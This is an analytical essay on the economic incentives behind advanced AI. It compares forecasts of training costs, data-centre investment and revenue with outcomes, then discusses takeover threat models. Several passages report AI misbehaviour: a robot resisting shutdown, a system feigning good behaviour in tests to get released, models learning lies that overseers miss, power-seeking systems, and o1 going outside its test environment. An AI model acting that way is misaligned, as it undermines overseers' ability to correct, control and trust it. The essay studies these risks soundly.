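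The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote mainly about how the machines would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a chess-playing robot would "resist being turned off" unless its designers took special precautions, because it can't win games when it is off. His *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) deals more with economic incentives. It begins with the military and economic pressures that were driving people to build autonomous systems, which by then was partly a description of the present rather than a prediction.

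Some early discussions treated security, much more than profit, as the main incentive to build advanced AI. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed "motivational defeaters", reasons why people might choose not to create superhuman machines even if they could. But he also described talking with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, who thought their government would not try to prevent such machines because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first. Shulman (2011) developed the point, arguing that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage and so give states a reason to pursue "even very dangerous research".

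Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described two motives for building advanced AI in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They wrote that as machines approached human ability in more fields, employers would want to replace workers with cheaper, more reliable machines. Once AI seemed within reach, governments and private groups might also race to build it, because it could make a small group more powerful than a superpower. They compared this to "bringing a gun to a knife fight". They also listed human reluctance among the factors that might slow progress.

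Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, described another way people could come to abandon caution in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one scenario, AI spreads through cars, household robots and military vehicles. Some of these systems make fatal mistakes, but smarter ones make fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. By the time a developer tests a much more capable system, the people who predicted disaster have been wrong for years, large industries depend on further progress, and governments consider AI vital to prosperity and defence. The new system behaves perfectly in testing because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released, and its release leads to disaster.

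In this scenario, commercial success makes people complacent, so even a company with no rivals could make the mistake. The scenario requires years of profitable AI, because people learn the wrong lesson from products that work. Bostrom offered it as an illustration of what could go wrong rather than as a forecast. Elsewhere in the book, he argued that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be explosive, but companies could still sell AI for many years before that transition began.

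| Text | Would money flow? | Would caution lose? | Who would build? | Years of profit before the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Not discussed | Perhaps it already had | People in general | Gradual progress, but no mention of profit |
| *Erewhon*, 1872 | Not directly | No, at the cost of a civil war | People competing with one another | Gradual progress, but no forecast of profit |
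| Wiener, 1948 to 1954 | Yes | Probably | Corporations, faster in wartime | Little; he expected rapid unemployment |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, but no amount | Yes | Whoever was not stopped | Growing automation, then a sudden end |
| Joy, 2000 | Yes | Not necessarily | Companies | Commercial products already existed |
| Omohundro, 2008 and 2014 | Yes, in 2014 | Possibly, without careful design | Armed forces and businesses | Not specified |
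| Chalmers, 2010 | Not central | Uncertain | Possibly rival states | Not specified |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Yes | Possibly, in an arms race | Governments and private groups | Rising demand for machine workers |
| Bostrom's scenario, 2014 | Yes | Yes, because of success | AI and robotics industries | Yes |

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the small project

Some people who feared AI expected almost no profit before the danger. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted the posts. ("Foom" is a nickname for a very fast takeoff.)

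Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Until then it would hardly affect the economy. An investor might still fund it, since even a tiny chance of that dominance could be worth the money. So the incentive to build something can be enormous even if it earns almost nothing before it succeeds.

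Hanson doubted that a real UberTool would work. Douglas Engelbart had proposed something like it in 1962, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson thought this was because good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them. If AI is similar, it should improve through broad markets, and other companies should be able to keep up.

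Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. For example, a lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices and shrinks if companies buy from one another, share standards or leak information. He thought information had become much leakier over history, which made a single overwhelming winner less likely. Yudkowsky agreed with the factors but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into improving it. He thought recursivity helped explain why human brains, unlike Engelbart, had taken over the world.

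Yudkowsky also said he would be "highly skeptical" of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in their plan would behave differently. When he and Hanson debated in person in 2011, he said he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement".

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described the disagreement with a metaphor from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above one. Yudkowsky used k to represent the return an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

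- If k is well below one, progress fizzles. Someone could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would not be worth the cost because people are cheaper to produce. Chipmakers would have little incentive to build new factories.
- If k is slightly above one, the first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the economy's mental work. They get cheaper and do more, and growth rises gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was a fair description.
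- If k is far above one, the first AI to cross the threshold quickly rewrites its software and buys or steals more computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. It soon solves problems such as predicting the structure of proteins, orders custom-made proteins from laboratories, and uses them to build its own molecular machinery.

The first nuclear reactor shows how sharp this kind of threshold can be. At a k of 1.0006, its output doubled every two minutes, and growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky stressed that he was not arguing that AI works like uranium. But if AI does have a threshold like this, its revenue could look unremarkable until shortly before a machine crosses it.

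### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected AI to add to GDP

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, stated the gradual view in measurable terms in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubled in one year (100 percent). He also expected AI that could produce growth of, say, 50 percent a year to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could produce 100 percent.

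Christiano's reasoning depended heavily on incentives. He argued that before anyone builds a machine that is excellent at improving itself, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre machine would be valuable, so companies would invest in it and try to get everything they could out of it. That would leave few easy gains for a small project to discover. People called this a slow takeoff, but Christiano pointed out that it implies bigger effects from AI sooner, because the world would change dramatically before superintelligence arrives as well as afterwards.

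Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in written conversations in 2021. Christiano still expected large economic effects first. Yudkowsky thought AI could destroy the world without any four-year doubling of economic output beforehand. He thought even very useful AI might add little to GDP, because regulation would keep it from transforming large industries such as housing and medicine. His view allowed for AI companies earning money before the danger arrived but did not require any particular amount, whereas Christiano's forecast required an obvious economic transformation first.

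These forecasts concern total output, which is a poor guide to what a few companies earn. A gain barely visible in GDP, like the small one Acemoglu estimated, can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A huge AI industry could therefore develop while the economy still looked fairly normal.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how smoothly AI's abilities would improve. In 2021, Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky had given the higher probability, the result counts mildly in favour of his view of AI progress, but it is not evidence about revenue.

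### Which forecast the boom fits

The boom looks much more like what Hanson and Christiano expected than like a brain in a basement. Several large companies sell AI to the public and talk constantly about return on investment. They are spending heavily on chips and data centres, which the AI in Yudkowsky's fastest scenario did not have to wait for. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system rather than a self-improving AI, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020.

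But the boom has not yet confirmed their predictions about growth. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so nobody can yet say whether Christiano got the order right. Hanson forecast much faster growth for an economy of copied human brains, which nobody has built, so his forecasts are also untested. AI has progressed rapidly with little effect on GDP, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described in 2021. This is weak evidence for his view, though, because economists who expected AI to be less useful also predicted small effects on GDP.

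Yudkowsky's side has two main replies. The first is that it is often easier to predict where a process will end than how it will get there. Yudkowsky and Soares make this distinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2013 that concrete scenarios add many assumptions. This reasonably defends the conclusion, but it abandons the basement scenario as a prediction. The route also matters for safety, because a long period of commercial development creates powerful companies with a stake in continuing, but gives everyone else more time to notice problems.

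The other reply is that the leap may still be ahead. Years of profit before human-level AI do not show that progress beyond it will be gradual, just as the reactor's behaviour below the threshold does not show what will happen above it. Vinge and Bostrom both described useful machines spreading through the economy before a sudden break.

Many of these writers foresaw strong reasons to build advanced AI, and Wiener and Vinge also saw why one person's or one country's refusal might not stop it. Fewer foresaw the long and profitable run-up that has happened. Hanson and Christiano expected one, and Bostrom described one as a possibility, but the project Yudkowsky pictured in 2011 could have gone from obscurity to disaster without selling a product.

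## Forecasts of AI spending and revenue, and what happened

Vinge and Bostrom expected AI to attract money but did not say how much. Later forecasters gave figures for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the figures with what companies spent and earned.

### The cost of training a model

In her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody would be willing to pay for it. TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the computing estimate on brains and evolution. For the spending forecast, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached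 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy.

That was a bold guess, since OpenAI earned only $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

Cotra's figure for 2025 was too high by about a factor of two. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July, cost around $490 million to train. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

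Cotra's growth rate was probably too low. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compared with 1.4-fold under Cotra's assumption. If costs have followed Epoch AI's trend since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion, compared with at most $2 billion on Cotra's path. No public estimate is close to $3 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026, and the highest is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. But the estimates cover only some models, so a more expensive run could be missing.

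The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The rest went on work such as experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. Final runs took 23 percent of the equivalent budget at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. A forecast that a leading company would spend $1 billion on developing models would have been much too low.

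Cotra's assumption about AI spending has held up better than her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. In 2020 her median estimate was around 2050. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, she moved it to around 2040. Her biggest mistake was underestimating how quickly better methods would reduce the computing power needed for a given result.

Other forecasters expected rising costs to slow AI progress. OpenAI found in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) calculated that at this pace the largest experiments would become ten times more expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He thought the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before becoming unaffordable. In *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) pointed out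 that if the trend continued, a single model would soon cost more than the United States produces in a year. They expected progress to depend less on increasing computing power and more on better methods.

They were right that the trend could not last. Epoch AI finds that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, whereas at the old rate they would have grown more than a million-fold. Cost did limit how fast spending could rise, but the limit was high enough to allow the boom. Fivefold growth still produced rapid progress, and companies kept finding the money for it.

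### Investment in data centres

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Many people thought this was far too high. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says investment is on track to reach $650–700 billion that year, which would make Aschenbrenner's figure 20 to 26 percent too low.

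Actual AI spending is a little uncertain because companies don't report it separately. They report capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets. For the four biggest American technology companies, this is now mainly data centres and chips, but it also includes things like Amazon's warehouses. In February, Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026) put these companies' combined planned capital expenditure for the year at about $650 billion, or about 2 percent of American output.

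Much of the money has little to do with building the most advanced systems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Aschenbrenner's success therefore shows that he foresaw the general demand for AI, but it is weaker evidence about how much companies would risk on advanced AI.

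### Revenue

Most forecasts of AI revenue have been too low, including those by people who expected AI to transform society. These forecasts usually refer to annualised revenue, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI analysed the survey and found that half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Respondents predicted AI's capabilities much more accurately than its revenue. They expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard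 mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7 percent.

The survey itself caused some of the error. It listed the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure that was months out of date; the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so starting from it would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

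Good forecasters missed it too. Cotra came third in the survey and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came fourteenth, but Matthews notes that their main mistake about 2025 was expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. (Matthews works for the organisation that published Cotra's report, under its new name.)

Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI develops extremely fast, projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026,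 while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. That estimate is consistent with Anthropic's own accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, or $68 billion a year.

In most other respects, *AI 2027* predicted faster change than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as the scenario described. The leading company is earning far more than the scenario projected, even though its AI is less advanced than projected.

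OpenAI and Anthropic also underestimated their own revenue. The Information reported that they had "optimistically" projected a combined $85 billion in revenue by 2027. Their annualised revenue had reached $105 billion by August 2026, according to You and Bye, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

Todd's own forecast may be the exception and turn out too high. He expected the leading developers' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. If it grows 47 percent again in the fourth, it will end the year at around $120 billion, and OpenAI would need about $105 billion for the total to match Todd's forecast. OpenAI had just over $40 billion in August.

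| Forecast | Date it was for | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), largest training run | 2025 | $1 billion | About $490 million | About twice too high |
| Aschenbrenner (2024), AI infrastructure | 2026 | $520 billion | $650–700 billion on track | 20–26% too low |
| AI Digest survey, revenue of three developers | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
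| *AI 2027* (2025), revenue of the largest company | September 2026 | $38 billion | $65–68 billion | More than 40% too low |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic combined | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion in August | Too low |
| Todd, revenue of leading developers | End of 2026 | $225 billion | $105 billion in August | Probably too high |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic overtakes OpenAI | Mid-2026 | It happens | Second quarter of 2026 | None |

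In the last forecast, Epoch AI simply extrapolated revenue growth of about tenfold a year for Anthropic and about 3.4-fold for OpenAI to estimate when Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that it has.

The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. When customers buy models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. The combined total is therefore also less reliable than it looks, and the superforecasters' error is small enough for this difference in accounting to matter.

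All these forecasts except Cotra's were made after ChatGPT had become a commercial success, so they test whether people could predict how far a visible boom would go. That is easier than predicting the boom itself, but most of the forecasts were still wrong.

### The doubters' record

Confident sceptics have done worse. The best-known is probably Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is a bubble. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* starts with a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He said the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow.

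All three companies have grown quickly since. Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Over the same periods, revenue rose 15 and 23 percent at Alphabet, Google's parent, and 17 and 18 percent at Microsoft. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was as bad as his prediction. Zitron apparently relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users. Meta's own numbers showed no lasting decline, and a small one would not have ruined the company anyway. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* describes the rest of Luu's review as "one wrong prediction after another".

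Luu is not an obvious enthusiast. In 2022, Luu reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong too. Luu owns some shares in AI companies through index funds and a few small investments in start-ups.

However, these growth figures do not show that AI is paying for itself. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and in the first half of 2026 its operating profit rose only 10 percent while its revenue rose 30 percent. AI could explain the gap if it is adding to Meta's costs faster than to its income, but so could other expenses. Zitron was wrong that these companies were dying, but they could still lose a great deal of money on data centres.

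### Small effects on the wider economy

The doubters have a stronger case about the whole economy. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Acemoglu made the same point about productivity in July.

This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because most of the forecasters Todd reviewed also expected no large effects by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The industry is also still small relative to the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. That is about 0.16 percent of world output, too little to stand out from normal year-to-year variation.

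Because GDP includes investment, building data centres also raises it in the year the work happens, even if they later stand empty. Productivity is a better test. If AI saves businesses much more labour than it requires, output per hour should eventually rise faster than it used to. If AI revenue grew to $1 trillion a year and productivity growth still had not sped up, it would start to look as though many customers were paying for experiments that didn't work, or spending as much on adapting to AI as they saved by using it.

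### Whether companies are overinvesting

Professional investors have become more worried about AI spending. Every month, Bank of America asks fund managers whether companies are investing too much or too little. In November 2025, more answered "too much" than "too little" for the first time in two decades, and Fortune (2025) reported that the main reason was the speed and financing of AI spending. By February 2026, 35 percent said companies were overinvesting, a record at the time.

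The record is now 38 percent. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports the results of the November 2026 survey of 169 investors managing $461 billion. Just over half expected at least one hyperscaler (a company that runs enormous data centres) to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. The investors named an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely but serious danger to markets. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that only 16 percent wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020.

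These answers show that the mood has changed, but they're not a forecast of collapse. The question about overinvesting covers companies in general, not just AI, and 62 percent did not say yes. On balance, the fund managers still held more technology shares than their benchmarks do. Investors can think the industry as a whole is spending too much and still want to own part of it. In February, the same survey had found record worry about overinvestment when investors were at their most optimistic since June 2021.

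Debt is a more specific reason to worry. A company can survive disappointing returns from data centres it paid for out of earnings, but if it borrowed, it still has to repay the money. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Fund managers in the November survey chose hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, ahead of private credit.

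### Investment, revenue, profit and social value

Believers tend to cite revenue and sceptics losses, because those figures suit their case. Revenue, losses, investment and the value of AI to society are all different things.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but its operating expenses of $17.5 billion exceeded that revenue, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), the company had made an operating profit in only one of its past seven quarters. The expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan reports a margin of 15 percent when those charges and the shares given to staff are excluded.

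Its net loss is even more misleading. Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, three times its revenue. Most of that came from debt that investors can convert into shares. The debt became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, even though Anthropic didn't spend the money.

Investment shows what people expect to earn later. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, half of it before the end of 2030. It must pay $69.8 billion of that by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year of revenue at its current rate. If sales stopped growing, its revenue would not cover those payments and its other costs. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could cover the gap for a while. If it failed to pay,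 much of the loss would fall on the companies that build and run its data centres, because its commitments are their future revenue.

None of these numbers measures social value, just as the polluting factory's profit didn't reflect the harm it did. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and its customers kept that money. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, according to TNW, and its accounts include the cost of serving them but not what ChatGPT is worth to them. A company can therefore do a lot of good while making a loss.

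### What a bubble would show

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its later earnings justify. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 to $2 trillion before its planned stock-market listing, or 22 to 29 times its annualised revenue. Investors would pay that only if they expected revenue to grow enormously. MarketWatch quotes the company's warning that it could not promise revenue would "continue to grow at all".

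Even if the forecasts are wrong, the incentive to build has been real, because people act on what they expect to earn. In the British railway mania of the 1840s, many shareholders lost their savings, but the companies still laid thousands of miles of track. The incentive premise holds if developers and investors believe in the reward for long enough to build a dangerous system.

Sceptics can reasonably reply that investors might lose faith in advanced AI before anyone can build it. If the money ran out years too early, the potential value of advanced AI would no longer attract enough investment, at least for a time. Progress would probably slow, since the largest training runs need new chips every year, but it would be unlikely to stop. The existing data centres would still work, and surviving companies could buy them cheaply from bankrupt ones. A machine that could do most human work would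 also be as valuable after a crash as before, so the underlying reason for building one would remain.

In 2020, someone who understood the economic incentives to build AI could have predicted that a great deal of money would go into it. Cotra did, and predicted the price of a training run five years ahead to within a factor of two. But the incentives alone don't show when customers will start paying or how quickly sales will then grow. Even a year ahead, well-informed people's revenue forecasts were off by almost half.

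If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's entire world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye, who don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Revenue growth will have to slow unless AI transforms the economy first. Carey said that growth in computing power would have to slow too, as did Lohn and Musser.

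## Two ways profit could lead to loss of control

Most doom arguments use profit only to explain why somebody builds and releases a dangerous system, which then does harm because its aims are misaligned. In other arguments, AI doesn't rebel, but companies and governments replace people with it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people gradually lose their influence because nobody needs their work. A reliable method of making AI obey its owner would prevent a rebellion, but it might do little to prevent this gradual loss of influence.

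### What Carlsmith thought people would build

Carlsmith sets out the argument about rebellious machines in unusual detail. He is concerned with what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system beats the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans to reach an objective, using a model of how the world works.
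- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world covers power itself. It could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it stopped people from switching it off.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but doesn't qualify, because it models nothing beyond the Go board. A program that writes a business plan on request but does nothing to carry it out doesn't qualify either, however good the plan is.

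A system with all three properties could often reach its objective more easily with more power, so its failures could be worse than ordinary accidents. The system could work against people trying to correct it, whereas nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up.

Carlsmith expects people to build APS systems mainly because they would be useful, but he admits that a company could get the same result by combining simpler systems. To automate a chief executive, for example, it might use separate systems to propose plans, predict their effect on earnings, predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and divide the work into tasks. The combined system would pursue the company's long-term earnings even though no single part did. People could do some of the steps as a safeguard, but that would slow everything down.

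He also thinks the available techniques might favour APS systems. Developers rarely have enough examples to train a separate system for every job, so it may be cheaper to train one system that understands the world broadly and then adapt it. Planning might also appear without anyone wanting it. A system trained only to predict text could learn to plan internally, because planning helps it predict what people will write.

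Carlsmith put the most weight on usefulness, but his point about techniques has held up especially well. Developers now train general models on enormous amounts of text and adapt them to thousands of jobs. That text describes companies, governments, computer security and AI itself, so a model can learn a lot about power even if its developer only wanted it to answer customers' emails. Carlsmith was more cautious about usefulness than his conclusion suggests. He noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task, and said it would be a substantial comfort if APS systems had no special advantage.

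### Why a flawed system could still sell

An AI system that obviously misbehaves is hard to sell, so Carlsmith worries more about systems that are useful and behave well in tests but would seek power in a situation the tests didn't cover.

A careful company could release such a system by mistake. Its testers can't try every situation, especially if the world is changing quickly and they don't understand how the system works. The system might also behave well in order to be released, as in Bostrom's scenario. Attempts to correct bad behaviour can make this deception harder to detect. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may become honest, or it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. Its test results will improve in both cases.

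A company could also release the system even if it knew the risk. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. They live in a laboratory and solve problems in return for food and entertainment. They could design vaccines, cure cancer or win elections for whoever used them, but they don't care about people and would seize power given a good chance. During a pandemic, people would find it very hard to leave them in the laboratory. Each use would give the chimpanzees a little more influence, until one of them had a good chance to seize power.

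This is good support for the claim that people would accept a known danger in return for a large benefit. But it doesn't support the claim that AI would be dangerous, because Carlsmith assumes from the start that the chimpanzees have selfish motives.

### Tools against agents

Companies might avoid this problem by selling AI that only gives information and leaves people to act on it. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, but the driver decides whether to take it. People who favour this approach call such systems tools rather than agents.

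The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would earn more than tools and drive them out of the market, partly because agents would be faster. Suppose an AI takes an hour to draft a contract and a lawyer takes another hour to check it. If the AI becomes 60 times faster, the total time falls from 120 minutes to 61. Removing the lawyer would then cut it to one minute. In general, if people's work takes up a fraction h of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets faster.

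People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but they gradually left more of the moves to the computer. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Chess is an unusually favourable example, though. Its rules never change, and the result of a game is known within hours. A company may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and a lawyer who catches one disastrous contract can save it enough money to cover the cost of many hours of checking.

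Branwen also argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn faster. In principle, an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always copy one by only giving advice. But this doesn't account for the harm an agent might do by mistake, such as emptying its owner's bank account, which a program that can only recommend shares can't do. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

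Eric Drexler expected customers to want something more limited. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that separate AI services could provide the translations, diagnoses, designs and computer programs people need, even at a superhuman level, without a single machine that has goals of its own. One service would develop new ones. Each job would have a limited purpose and a limited budget of time and computing power, so the system doing it would gain nothing from taking over the world.

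Drexler thought this would also be good business. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, collects experience from the whole fleet, trains new software centrally and tests it before sending it out. With a million cars, experience accumulates a million times faster than with one, and the maker can correct a mistake everywhere after it has happened once. Drexler also argued that competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. That seems plausible for decisions that a board makes once a year, since making them in a second would save very little.

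He didn't think a world of services would be safe. Somebody could use the services to build an unrestricted agent, and he singled out machines that pursue money without limit as a particularly difficult problem. But anyone who could already buy almost any service would have less reason to build such a machine.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that economic incentives may even favor less goal-directed systems. An employer who tells a sales manager to raise revenue also expects honesty, common sense and respect for the law, and a manager who would do anything to reach the target is a liability. Customers might therefore pay for AI that can plan a task but has no overriding goal.

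In 2026, the market looks partly like Branwen's forecast and partly like Drexler's. Companies sell agents that write, run and repair software for hours at a time. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that developers make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. So Branwen was right that many people would pay for actions as well as advice. But customers mostly pay for tasks that have an end, such as fixing a fault or preparing a report, and the AI services Drexler described included agents with limited jobs.

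Drexler was less accurate when he imagined that many specialised systems would provide the services. A single general model can now translate, write software and give medical advice. He later acknowledged that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

The limits on a general model come mainly from its instructions and permissions, rather than from what it is able to do. A translation program can't break into a computer, whereas a general model translating a document may be able to but have no reason to. If Anyone Builds It describes how o1, an OpenAI model, escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. This is poor evidence that o1 wanted power for itself, because it was still doing the job its testers had set. But it does show that an agent may go outside its limits to finish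 a limited job.

### A company with no people in it

The arguments so far depend on a machine acting against its owners. Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes how things could go wrong without such a machine.

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants technology to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

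The company replaces its inventor with a program that designs better batteries. Then it replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs businesses better than any person. Each change makes it more profitable. An automated investment fund becomes its owner. Finally, the mother disappears too, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, open new mines and even spread into space without benefiting anyone.

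Replacing the customers is much harder to imagine than replacing the workers. Alexander points out that the earliest companies must sell to people, and later ones must sell either to people or to companies that ultimately serve them. People also have to provide the original investment, so they should remain the ultimate owners, however many funds sit in between. Two automated companies could in theory support each other forever, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine more steel. But nobody would have a good reason to set that up, so it would have to happen by accident.

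He suggests that companies could also drift away from what people want. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the final customer, and each layer preserved 99 percent of what the customer wanted, only about 37 percent would survive. Real supply chains don't have to work like this, because customers who get the wrong product complain, and their complaints travel back up the chain. The argument is more convincing if the final customers have become too poor for their complaints to matter.

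Pueyo, an ecologist, explains how owners might lose out as well. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment and that governments leave markets almost entirely alone. The money that companies keep for growth is:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

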